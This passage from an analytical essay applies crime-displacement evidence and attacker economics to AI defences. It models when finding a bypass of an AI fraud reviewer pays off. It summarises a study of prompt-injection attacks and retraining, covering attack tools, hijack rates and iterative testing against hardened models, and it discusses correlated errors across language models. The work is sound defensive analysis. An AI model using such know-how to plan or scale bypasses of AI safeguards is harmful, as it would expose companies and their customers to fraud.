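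Thieves can't tell which cars have a Lojack transmitter, so they can't avoid those cars, and any fall in thefts benefits every car owner in the city. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities after Lojack arrived. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so thieves don't seem to have switched to burglary or robbery. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), every three transmitters in a central city prevented one theft a year, and the people who bought them received less than a tenth of the benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more transmitter was as much as 15 times its cost, so far too few people were buying them.

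About 2% of a city's cars had Lojack five years after its introduction, but even a small share matters to professionals because they handle many stolen cars. If 3% of cars have a transmitter, a workshop that takes apart 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one of them, according to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study. That one car can lead the police to the workshop. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack led to the break-up of 53 such workshops, and police made arrests three times as often when a stolen car had Lojack.

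Car theft fell by 50% in Boston after Lojack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles. These are raw changes, and crime was changing fast for other reasons at the time, so they don't measure Lojack's effect. Cars were also becoming harder to steal. US vehicle theft fell by 80% between 1990 and 2020. Farrell found in *The Great American Car Crime Decline* that thefts of cars with electronic immobilisers fell by 80% relative to a matched control group. Thefts of new, secure cars fell before thefts of older ones. Some thieves may have turned to older cars in the meantime, but not enough to stop the long decline.

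Thieves in Mexico knew which cars had the Lojack tracking device because Ford fitted it free to certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which ones. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) found that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. But thieves stole about 22 more cars of the same models a year in states without Lojack, so 18% of the prevented thefts moved there. He found no clear increase for other cars, probably because many thieves were supplying a market for particular parts.

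The same device therefore protected strangers in one country and harmed some in another, and the main difference was whether thieves could see who had it. Even in Mexico, only 18% of the prevented thefts reappeared. That is about halfway between the two results in the two-channel illustration, where the rise on B cancels 39% of the fall on A when the budget is fixed and none of it when attackers can buy effort. The estimate is sensitive to method, however. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), an earlier version of the study, concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of the prevented ones.

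### Airport metal detectors

The US installed metal detectors at its airports in January 1973, and hijackings dropped steeply. In 1978, the economist William Landes credited the detectors with preventing more than 2.7 hijackings a quarter in the US, but he did not look at what would-be hijackers did instead. Enders and Sandler examined this in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), using quarterly records of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They found that other kinds of attack increased.

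Gaibulloev and Sandler report that metal detectors reduced hijackings worldwide by just over 12 a quarter. Other hostage-takings rose by about 4 a quarter at first and by just over 5 in the longer run, which offset less than half of that reduction. An updated analysis found that attacks with casualties also rose, by about 9 a quarter in the short run and about 12 in the long run. On these figures, the metal detectors are a clear case of malign displacement, because most hijackings before 2001 had caused few casualties and terrorists replaced them with bloodier attacks.

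Other estimates of the total are no more encouraging. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention methods, reports on a meta-analysis of five studies of airport security. It found about 6 fewer hijackings in each period and about 7 more attacks of other kinds, and the combined effect was not statistically significant. (This doesn't prove that the effect was zero, and nearly all the data are from before 1989.)

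One likely reason terrorists moved so much more than car thieves is that they are close to the fixed-budget case. A terrorist group has a limited number of members and amount of money, which it wants to use for attacks, and it has no better-paid work to switch to. When the US fortified its embassies, terrorists killed more diplomats outside the embassy grounds.

Attackers also change the timing of their attacks. After the US bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British targets rose sharply and then dropped within a few quarters, because terrorists had brought forward attacks they were already planning. The average number of attacks didn't change, so anyone who looked only at the quiet months would have wrongly concluded that the raid had worked.

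Enders concluded that governments should go after terrorists' money, weapons and recruits instead of guarding one kind of target after another, he told Bocchino in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. The two-channel illustration supports this conclusion, at least where effort is scarce. Cutting the attackers' budget from 100 units to 62.5 reduces the total loss to 112, the same as automating channel A, but the budget cut lowers the loss on each channel to 56, so nobody ends up worse off.

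### Does this hold online?

All this evidence is about cars, streets and airports, so whether it applies online depends on which of the causes still operate there. There are good reasons to expect more displacement online. Street offenders mostly stay near places they know, and they are less likely to move the farther they would have to go. Online, distance hardly matters, and one shop's login page looks much like another's. The finding that benefits tend to spread to neighbouring streets is therefore the least relevant part of the evidence. Changes of target, method or type of crime are closer to what online attackers do, and for those changes displacement was more common than diffusion.

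Online criminals can also share tools. A cash machine robber must learn new skills to forge cheques, but an online fraudster can buy or copy what he needs, and AI can increasingly do the skilled parts for him. Large-scale fraud is also a business, and the guide expects people who offend for money to look for other targets. Spammers have changed tactics whenever filters improved, and payment fraudsters have moved from using stolen cards to deceiving customers.

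The opposite argument also starts from the fact that attackers can switch targets easily. If trying another target takes almost no effort, they have probably tried it already. A program can test stolen passwords on a thousand websites at once, so being blocked by one doesn't make the other 999 more attractive. This matches the version of the illustration in which attackers buy effort at a price and losses on B don't change. Easy switching leads to displacement only if something else attackers need is scarce.

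Many frauds depend on something scarce. A gang may have only a limited number of money mules, for example. If one bank's AI makes its accounts useless to the gang, the gang can use those mules to receive money from another bank's customers. Time to talk to victims is also scarce, as long as people have to do the talking. So displacement should be strongest for crimes that need mules or human labour, and weakest for those that software carries out from start to finish.

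If AI removes the need for human labour, attackers may have less reason to move from one target to another, but defenders could still end up losing more. In the version with a price for effort, halving that price from 0.71 to 0.35 doubles the loss on every channel. The total loss after automation would then be 177 instead of 88, which is more than the defender's initial loss of 141.

When attackers use the same tool against many targets, defending one target can also protect the others. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an attack costs $50,000 to develop and would bring in $40,000 from one large marketplace and a total of $30,000 from hundreds of small shops. If the marketplace can stop the attack, the remaining $30,000 doesn't cover the cost, so nobody develops it and the shops are safe too. But this works only if the marketplace has its defence in place before someone develops the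 attack. Once an attacker has spent the $50,000, he might as well use the attack on the small shops for as long as it works.

Online defenders could copy Lojack by hiding which accounts or payments a model checks. Attackers would then have to treat every account as a risk. But Lojack was hard to test for, since a thief who guessed wrong could go to prison and get a workshop shut down. The spammers who sent test messages to their own Hotmail accounts risked only those accounts. A hidden check will therefore protect unchecked accounts and payments only if attackers lose a lot by triggering it, for instance because the bank lets a transfer reach the mule and then freezes the money.

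## Why one bypass can repay a large investment

The attackers in the two-channel example treated each defence as fixed and only chose where to work. An attacker can also pay to find a way past a defence. The search for a bypass costs money up front, but each later use is cheap, so whether the search is profitable depends largely on how often the bypass works before the defender closes it.

### The break-even reach

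Let F be the cost of finding a bypass, s the share of attempts that succeed with it, V the gain per success and c the cost per attempt. The reach of the bypass, n, is the number of attempts for which it works before the defender closes it. Each attempt brings in sV on average and costs c, so

profit = n(sV − c) − F

This is Herley's profit condition with the one-off cost written separately. The average cost of an attempt is c + F/n, which falls as the reach, n, grows. Carlini and colleagues use nearly the same formula for software flaws, but leave out the success rate and the cost per attempt. Programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, also cost far more to develop than to run.

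Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even reach:

n = F / (sV − c)

If sV is less than c, every attempt loses money and no reach is large enough.

### Three outcomes for one AI reviewer

In this example with invented numbers, a company's human reviewers let through 5% of fraudulent attempts. Each attempt costs the attacker $8, and each success transfers $200 from a victim to the attacker. The average attempt therefore brings in $10, for a profit of $2. Attackers make 100,000 attempts a year, and 5,000 succeed. Victims lose $1 million, and attackers make a profit of $200,000.

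The company then switches to an AI reviewer that lets through 0.5%. An ordinary attempt now brings in $1 and still costs $8, so attackers stop making them. But for $50,000 an attacker can find a bypass that succeeds 60% of the time. Each attempt with it brings in $120 on average, a profit of $112, so the attacker breaks even after about 447 attempts (50,000 / 112). Victims lose $120 per attempt, so their losses reach the old $1 million after about 8,333 attempts.

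| Reach of the bypass | Victims' loss | Attackers' profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0 (nobody invests) | $0 |
| 447 | $54,000 | about $0 |
| 1,000 | $120,000 | $62,000 |
| 5,000 | $600,000 | $510,000 |
| 8,333 | $1,000,000 | $883,000 |
| 20,000 | $2,400,000 | $2,190,000 |
| *Human reviewers, for comparison* | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |

Below a reach of 447, no attacker pays for the search and the AI reviewer stops all the fraud. Between 447 and 8,333, an attacker does pay, but victims still lose less than they did under human review. Above 8,333, victims lose more than they did under human review, even though the AI reviewer is ten times as accurate on ordinary attempts.

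Attackers exceed their old profit at a much lower reach, about 2,232. Under human review they spent $800,000 a year on attempts, 95% of which failed, and a bypass saves them most of that expense. When reach is between 2,232 and 8,333, victims lose less than before, but attackers earn more and can use the extra profit to fund the search for another bypass.

Better accuracy on ordinary attempts would not help this company. An attempt costs $8 and a success earns $200, so ordinary fraud loses money once a reviewer lets through less than 4% of attempts. Cutting the AI reviewer's rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would therefore change nothing in the table. A human team that let through 3.9% would also have driven the ordinary attackers away.

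A bypass would have been a poor investment against the human team. Suppose there are 100 reviewers, the company assigns cases at random, and a $50,000 search finds a trick that fools only one of them, 60% of the time. The attacker's overall success rate rises from 5% to 5.55%, and the increase is worth $1.10 per attempt. He would need about 45,000 attempts to recover the $50,000, roughly 100 times as many as against the AI reviewer.

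In two recent models, a better defence can also increase the reward for beating it. In *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), which deals with mobile networks, stronger defences drive out some attackers but raise what a capable one gains from a new route, because the old routes now earn less. In the company example, an attacker who succeeded 30% of the time made $52 an attempt, so a bypass would have added $60. Once ordinary attempts earn nothing, it adds the full $112. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes a defender and an attacker who both choose how much to spend on AI. The more the defender spends, the more the attacker gains from each extra dollar spent weakening that defence, because there is more of it to weaken. Both results are theoretical, and their size depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

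### More bypasses and bigger prizes

If attackers find several bypasses a year, the victims' loss depends on the total number of uses. Eight bypasses with a reach of 1,000 each cost victims $960,000 a year, slightly less than they lost under human review, and nine cost them more than they lost then. Twenty bypasses with a reach of 400 each would also allow 8,000 uses, but nobody would pay to find any of them. Many short-lived bypasses can therefore be harmless even when a few longer-lived ones would do harm.

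Attackers keep searching as long as they expect the next bypass to earn more than it costs to find. Suppose each bypass costs 20% more to find than the last, because attackers find the easiest ones first. At a reach of 1,000, a bypass earns $112,000 before search costs. The fifth costs about $104,000 to find and the sixth about $124,000, so attackers stop after five, and victims lose $600,000 in all. If AI cuts the cost of the first search from $50,000 to $5,000, attackers find eighteen bypasses before stopping, and victims lose $2.16 million.

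How far AI will cut F is uncertain. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents can reduce it substantially for attacks on software. But *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) points out that a cheaply found flaw may have no value to an attacker, and that a reliable attack costs more than the computing used to find the flaw. Failed searches also add to F. If one $50,000 search in four succeeds, a bypass costs $200,000 on average and the break-even reach rises to about 1,786.

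Defenders can try to raise F, but a partial increase may achieve little. At a reach of 5,000 a bypass earns $560,000 before the cost of the search. Raising that cost from $50,000 to $500,000 would take most of the attacker's profit and still leave the search worthwhile, so each bypass would cost victims the same $600,000 as before. (They would gain if attackers short of cash could then afford fewer searches.)

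Attacks also become more profitable when the reviewer protects something more valuable. If the company raises the refunds its AI reviewer can approve from $200 to $2,000, the break-even reach falls from 447 to 42. A bypass with a reach of 400, which nobody would have paid for before, now costs victims $480,000. Ordinary attempts also become profitable again, even though the reviewer is as accurate as before, because 0.5% of $2,000 is $10, which is more than the $8 cost.

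Sharing a defence has a similar effect. If a bypass works 300 times at one company before that company closes it, an attacker has no reason to invest in attacking that company alone. But if ten such companies use the same AI reviewer and close the bypass separately, he can use it 3,000 times. He makes $286,000, and each company's customers lose $36,000. Schechter and Smith (2003) studied this problem in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief*, for software that many organisations install and that a thief can attack through a single flaw. They concluded that organisations can protect themselves better by helping to protect each other. In the example, one company could remove the attacker's reason to invest by warning the other nine as soon as it closed the bypass, provided the warning arrived before he had used the bypass 447 times in total.

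### Attackers who avoid work

Software flaws offer a way to test this reasoning on real attackers. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Building one takes a lot of work but reusing it takes little, and it works until users install a fix, called a patch. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) proposed that criminals who attack computers in bulk won't build a new exploit while an old one still earns enough.

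In their model, an exploit works on a share θ of N computers. Owners install patches at rate λ, so the number of computers still open to attack after time t is

N × θ × e^(−λt)

The attacker can add another exploit at a one-off cost C. If each compromised computer earns him r, and the new exploit opens M computers that the old one couldn't reach, the best time to introduce it is

T = (1/δ) × log( C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ) )

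Here δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later, and C/r is the number of compromised computers needed to repay the exploit. He waits longer if the exploit costs more, and less if it opens more new computers. Suppose an exploit needs 1,000 computers to repay it and λ equals δ, so half of M counts toward that number. The wait before introducing the exploit is then 43% shorter if it opens 1,900 new computers than if it opens none, and there is no reason to wait if it opens 2,000.

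If two flaws affect the same version of a program, every computer with one flaw also has the other. The second exploit then reaches no new computers, so M is zero. Allodi and his co-authors therefore predicted that bulk attackers would mostly use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and replace their exploits slowly. Their model produces the textbook attacker, who uses every available flaw, only when new exploits cost nothing.

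The researchers tested these predictions on records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They matched 1,573 types of attack to the flaws they used, leaving out 112 that could have referred to several flaws. They then compared pairs of attacks on similar computers, with more than two million observations. The second attack in a pair could use the same flaw again, a different flaw in another version of the program, or a different flaw in the same version. If attackers avoid work, repeats should be the most common and different flaws in the same version the rarest.

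Repeats dominated in all four categories of software. The full ordering held for browser plug-ins. The researchers found only repeats for office programs, which fits the prediction but doesn't test the rest of the ordering. For servers, the difference between the two rarer kinds was too small to rank them.

Internet Explorer seemed to contradict the theory, since attackers used different flaws in the same version more often than flaws in different versions. One pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7 caused the whole reversal. The published exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so C was close to zero and attackers had almost no work to avoid. This exception supports the model's logic, but it also shows how the one-exploit pattern could end if new exploits took almost no work to make with AI.

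Attackers were slow to change exploits. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same one. An earlier version of the study, *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, estimates that a complete change takes three to four years.

The evidence has limits. The statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers were attacked, and the data are more than a decade old and come from one company's customers. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge that exploits may be scarce because few people can write them, although they think the competitive trade in exploits makes this less likely. They assume that attackers can disguise an old exploit with almost no effort. That assumption would fail if defenders could recognise every variant of an attack, which some AI defences aim to do.

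The study suggests that fraudsters targeting a company with an AI reviewer will mostly rely on one bypass at a time. A second bypass with the same success rate would gain them nothing while the first still worked. A defender who finds ten bypasses and closes nine may therefore see no fall in losses if attackers are using the tenth. Closing the one in use cuts losses at once and forces attackers to search for another. Closing the other nine still helps, because each one left open makes that search easier.

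### The market for exploits

The person who finds a bypass can sell it or rent it out, so the uses that repay F can come from many customers. For *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) joined a Russian criminal market and recorded the prices of 38 exploit packages, which ranged from $100 to $8,000. Exploit kits, which are ready-made tools, rented for an average of $694 for three weeks. At that price, 73 rentals would repay a $50,000 search.

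Price also predicted use, with each doubling in an exploit's price associated with half the odds that Symantec had seen it in mass attacks. We would expect this if attackers weigh costs against returns, but the sample contained only 55 exploits from one market, and less useful exploits may differ from popular ones in ways other than price.

Reach varies enormously. Allodi cites research on about 20 flaws that attackers had exploited before the software makers knew of them. Two of the flaws accounted for millions of attacks, and most of the others for a few dozen each. With such extremes, the typical bypass is a poor guide to the risk. Suppose that in the company example, 19 out of 20 bypasses have a reach of 100 and the other has a reach of 20,000. An attacker who can't tell them apart in advance would lose money on 19 searches and still make about $1.45 million overall. A defender who looked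 at the first ten bypasses would probably conclude that none was worth finding.

### What happened when AI found more flaws

According to the security firm VulnCheck, more than 100,000 security flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). About 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws, were known to have been exploited (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

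A steady share of exploited flaws means that their number grows as fast as the number of recorded flaws. At 1.4%, 50,000 recorded flaws would include 700 exploited ones, and 100,000 would include 1,400. The share would have to halve to 0.7% for the number of exploited flaws to stay at 700.

The share was steady within 2026 but lower than in 2025. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.4% in the first half of the year, down from 1.9% a year earlier. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) counts 884 newly exploited flaws in all of 2025, so the 1,363 by mid-November 2026 were already 54% more. If the number had grown as fast as recorded flaws did, it would have been about 1,840.

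The work-averse model can explain why it grew more slowly. Attackers gain little from another flaw in a program they can already exploit, but a flaw in a different program gives them access to more computers. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that a third of the newly exploited flaws were in software for managing websites, many of them in separate add-ons for WordPress. Each add-on has its own users, so attackers could exploit many add-ons while still using only one exploit per version of each.

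Garrity also found that attackers began exploiting roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. This suggests that the supply of flaws didn't limit them. A lack of published exploit code didn't limit them in 2025 either. According to a VulnCheck (2026) press release, 10,480 of that year's flaws had exploit code, 16.5% more than the year before. AI-written code, some of it useless, accounted for much of the growth. About 420 flaws with 2025 identifiers were added to the company's list of exploited flaws that year.

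Exploitation seems to have sped up later in 2026. VulnCheck had counted 495 newly exploited flaws by the end of June, or 19 a week. If its November figure uses the same definition, it added 868 in the next 19 weeks, or about 45 a week. Garrity had warned in his analysis of the first half that exploitation often follows publication by months or years, so a low early share of exploited flaws might not last. He also found that the median time from publication to first known exploitation had dropped from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. In the work-averse model, attackers wait less when exploits take less work to develop. Google's researchers think criminals may be using AI to turn published patches into attacks (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*).

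Other counts also show that exploitation grew, though they differ on how much. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026), Hinton reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% in a year while published flaws rose 105%.

The share of recorded flaws that are exploited is an unreliable measure, and Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, does not calculate it. More organisations can now issue official IDs for flaws, which increases the number recorded without making any software less safe. The number of exploited flaws avoids this problem, though it still depends on how hard researchers look.

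Attacks on medical software in November 2026 fit the work-averse model less well. More than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a free system for patient records, were published that month. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of the system and, over 23 days, recorded more than 1,000 attacks on them that used eight different flaws (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). The attacks came from 12 internet addresses, so several attackers may each have used only one or two flaws. But if the same attackers used many, exploits for this system must have taken so little effort that they had little reason to stop at one, as with the Internet Explorer pair.

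None of these counts measures the damage attackers did, because they leave out reach. In the company example, victims lose $6 million whether attackers use 100 bypasses with a reach of 500 each or one bypass with a reach of 50,000. A catalogue would show 100 entries in the first case and one in the second.

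## What limits the reach of a bypass

Attackers can use the same bypass 50 times against one defender and 50,000 times against another. The number depends on how quickly the defender finds and closes the bypass, how freely attackers can test the defence, how many other defences share the weakness, and whether an independent check reviews what the first defence approves. Each of these factors changes the reach n or the success rate s in the attacker's profit, n(sV − c) − F. For the company with the AI reviewer, a bypass costs $50,000 to find and succeeds 60% of the time, so attackers break even at a reach of about 447. These figures, and all later ones for that company, are invented.

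### Detection and repair

A bypass keeps working until the defender notices it, and then until the repair is finished. If each attempt has a chance q of exposing the bypass, and the attacker makes r attempts a day during a repair that takes D days, the expected reach is

n = 1/q + r × D

Suppose one attempt in 200 leads to a complaint that exposes the bypass, and the repair takes two days. An attacker who makes 100 attempts a day can expect a reach of 400 attempts, too few to recover the cost of finding the bypass. At 1,000 attempts a day, the attacker can expect a reach of 2,200 and a profit of about $196,000. Slow repairs therefore help automated attackers most, because they can make more attempts before the repair is finished.

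The company could instead look for weaknesses before attackers do. Suppose its reviewer has ten weaknesses that cost $50,000 each to find, and attackers will use only one of them this year. Finding all ten would cost $500,000. If the company waits and refunds its customers, it loses $120 per attempt, so waiting is cheaper if it closes the bypass within about 4,170 attempts.

Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled this choice as an "iterated weakest link". A defender has an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks, each of which would lose him $25,000. In each round he decides which attacks to block, and the attacker uses the cheapest one left if it is profitable. The attacker knows what each attack costs to carry out, but the defender has only estimates, which start at $15,000 and rise by $1,000 from one attack to the next. If the estimates are exact, the defender blocks the 11 cheapest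 attacks and the attacker gives up. The less reliable the estimates are, the more likely he is to block the wrong attacks.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Attacks blocked at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defender decides once* | | | |
| None | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% |
| High | 0 | 100% | none |
| *Defender can add defences later* | | | |
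| None | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Moderate | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |

In Böhme and Moore's model, when uncertainty is moderate, a defender who can add defences later does best to start with nine and see where the attacks land. He suffers more attacks than if he had started with 12, but wastes less on unneeded defences. Waiting is rational when the defender doesn't know which weakness attackers will choose, can fix it afterwards and can afford the first loss. The last condition is doubtful for a shared AI reviewer, because the model fixes the loss from an attack at $25,000, whereas a bypass with a reach of 20,000 would cost the company's customers $2.4 million. The model also includes only the defender's own losses, so waiting may be right for him but bad for everyone else.

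The model assumes that a fix works, which isn't guaranteed with AI. Developers often repair an AI model by collecting attacks that succeeded and training the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of repair on prompt injection, which is text placed in material that an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. Two automated tools attacked the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 attacks that worked, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three kinds of attack that were new to both copies. The most successful kind hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of the test tasks, and the other copy in 27.5%.

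The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other combinations of model and training method. But the test had only 40 tasks. The main result was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the gap in the other combinations was only one or two tasks. Both copies were probably still safer than the original model, since the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the original (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

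More examples can mislead because many of them may use the same trick. Rewarding a tool for every success gives it no incentive to find a second trick while the first still works. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but these measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could pass them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. When He and colleagues sorted the attacks by strategy, they found that both collections stopped adding new strategies early on. If thousands of attacks are rewordings of five tricks, training on all of them blocks at most those five. Attackers can still use a sixth trick, or an old one that still works when reworded, so n keeps growing after the repair.

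Retraining can also make a model worse at its job. One model in the study completed 40% of ordinary tasks before retraining and 15% after retraining with the worst combination of data and method. The researchers suggest that models learn to give up whenever something looks suspicious. Their own system, which rewards the attack tool for finding new strategies and trains the model to keep working on the user's task, mostly avoided this problem. The small model from the main comparison completed 62% of ordinary tasks before this training and 65% after.

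### Freedom to test

Attackers who can revise an attack after seeing its result do much better than those who can't. Zorz reports that ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against small models that He and colleagues had hardened with their own system. Attackers with about 250 tries per task succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

Testing raises s, but whether it is profitable depends on how much each test costs. Suppose that 250 tries give an attacker a 10% chance of getting $200 from the company, an expected gain of $20. If every try is a real claim that costs him $8, he spends $2,000 for that expected $20. If he can practise on his own copy of the reviewer, the tries cost him almost nothing, and any bypass he finds may work on many other claims. He can easily get a copy if the company uses a freely available model or a product that anyone can subscribe to.

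A defender can make an attacker's tests slower or less informative. Suppose an attacker needs 40 rounds of revision, each of which depends on the result of the last. With instant verdicts he could finish in an afternoon, but if every verdict takes three days he needs four months. He could save time by testing many versions at once, though a batch of similar claims is easier to notice. Honest customers also have to wait three days, and if the company gives no reasons for a refusal, a customer the model refused by mistake can't tell what to correct.

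### Defences that fail together

Correlated failure is the tendency of several defences, or copies of one, to fail on the same input. It lets an attacker reuse a bypass elsewhere without having to search for another. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance made computing less secure, because when nearly everyone runs the same software, one flaw exposes nearly everyone.

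Popular software also attracts more attackers. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) cites a model in which criminals write no malware for Macs until Macs have a sixth of the market. This assumes, for example, that security software stops 80% of attacks on Windows and none on Macs. At that market share, the 20% of attacks that succeed against the five sixths of computers running Windows reach as many victims as unopposed attacks on Macs.

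The security expert Marcus Ranum rejected the 2003 argument against software monocultures, and Schneier, who co-wrote it, later conceded much of Ranum's case in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). Schneier points out that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their networks, security software and updates. Variety is also expensive, and one system locked down by experts can be safer than two managed by non-experts. A second system adds little variety and has its own flaws.

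Others have defended shared software more directly. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) calls a monoculture a sensible defence if it comes with automated diversity, which makes each copy differ internally in ways that break attacks built for another copy. Geer, Jardine and Leverett accept that large providers are often better at security because they see more attacks. They cite a study in which commercial antivirus software stopped 62% of malicious programs on first exposure and up to another 16.5% within a month.

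The Storm worm gives less reason to expect that a bypass of an AI reviewer will have limited reach. Whether a worm infects a computer depends on much besides the operating system, but an AI reviewer's verdict depends mainly on the model and the text it reads, and an attacker can send the same text to every company. Companies can still give the model different instructions or add their own checks.

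Defenders can limit the reach of a bypass by buying different models, but only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

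Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. He compared their verdicts on 1,000 pairs with the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one such failure. People also make some of the same mistakes, but fewer. On three sets of sentences, human judges were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes by the same measure, and the models between 2.2 and 2.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar contrast in forecasting. Over 568 questions, the errors of three leading models had an average correlation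 of 0.77, whereas the usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Several models can all fail on the same input even when the average correlation between their errors is low. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few of these problems might have a wrong answer key. But Chen also proves that pairwise correlations aren't enough to determine how often all the models fail together, which a company that relies on several models needs to know.

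A more different model may also be a worse one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing different checkers can make their errors less correlated, but this may not help if the second checker is less accurate. If two checkers each wrongly accept 10% of false claims, both accept 4.2% of them when the correlation is 0.36 and 3.3% when it is 0.26. But if the less correlated second checker wrongly accepts 15%, the shared rate is 4.3%, and the benefit is lost. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families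 lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that rate rose slightly.

All these studies measure ordinary mistakes, while an attacker looks for the worst ones. Suppose ten companies each have their own reviewer and would close a bypass after 300 uses. If a bypass for one reviewer has a 10% chance of working on each of the others, and the attacker can find out where it works with little effort, the expected reach is 300 + 9 × 0.1 × 300, or 570 uses, which is enough to make the search profitable.

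### Checks that block and checks that delay

A second check helps if it catches what the first one misses. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, compares two ways of layering defences. The first relies on at least one layer holding. If each of k defences fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attacks gets past them all is

L = 1 − (1 − p^k)^N

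Weak layers can provide strong protection when combined. If each layer independently fails 43% of the time, ten layers limit the chance of any breach to 0.1% across five attacks. Twenty layers keep it at 0.1% across about 21,000 attacks.

The other approach is to assume that the attacker will beat every layer and try to catch him while he works. If each layer takes him time τ to beat, and the defender detects him at rate λ, he gets through all k layers unnoticed with probability e^(−λτk). With λτ = 1, the chance is about 37% for one layer and about one in 22,000 for ten. If AI makes attackers and defenders faster by the same factor, this probability doesn't change, though attackers can make more attempts in the same amount of time.

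Delay matters most against attackers who learn. In Lohn's example, a defence stays broken once an attacker has beaten it. With 15 defences that each take 20 attempts to beat on average, blocking alone would not stop an attacker who kept trying. But if each failed attempt carries a 5% risk of detection, and detection lets the defender repair everything, there is less than a 5% chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through. Doubling the number of defences, the average number of attempts each one takes, or the detection rate cuts that chance to less than one in ten million.

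These results depend on the layers failing independently. If all the layers share a blind spot that covers one attack in 1,000, about 21 of 21,000 attacks get through however many layers there are. Lohn also assumes that attackers don't tell one another what they have learned, although some sell exploits. He leaves out one benefit to defenders, which is that a repair prompted by one attacker can also stop the others.

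For the company with the AI reviewer, a check that blocks fraud lowers the success rate, s. If it stopped half of the fraud the reviewer approves, s would fall from 60% to 30% and the break-even reach would rise from 447 to about 962. The check would have to stop more than 93% of that fraud to make the bypass worthless at any reach. A check that detects the bypass can be much weaker, because it only has to catch it once.

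### Auditing 2% of approvals

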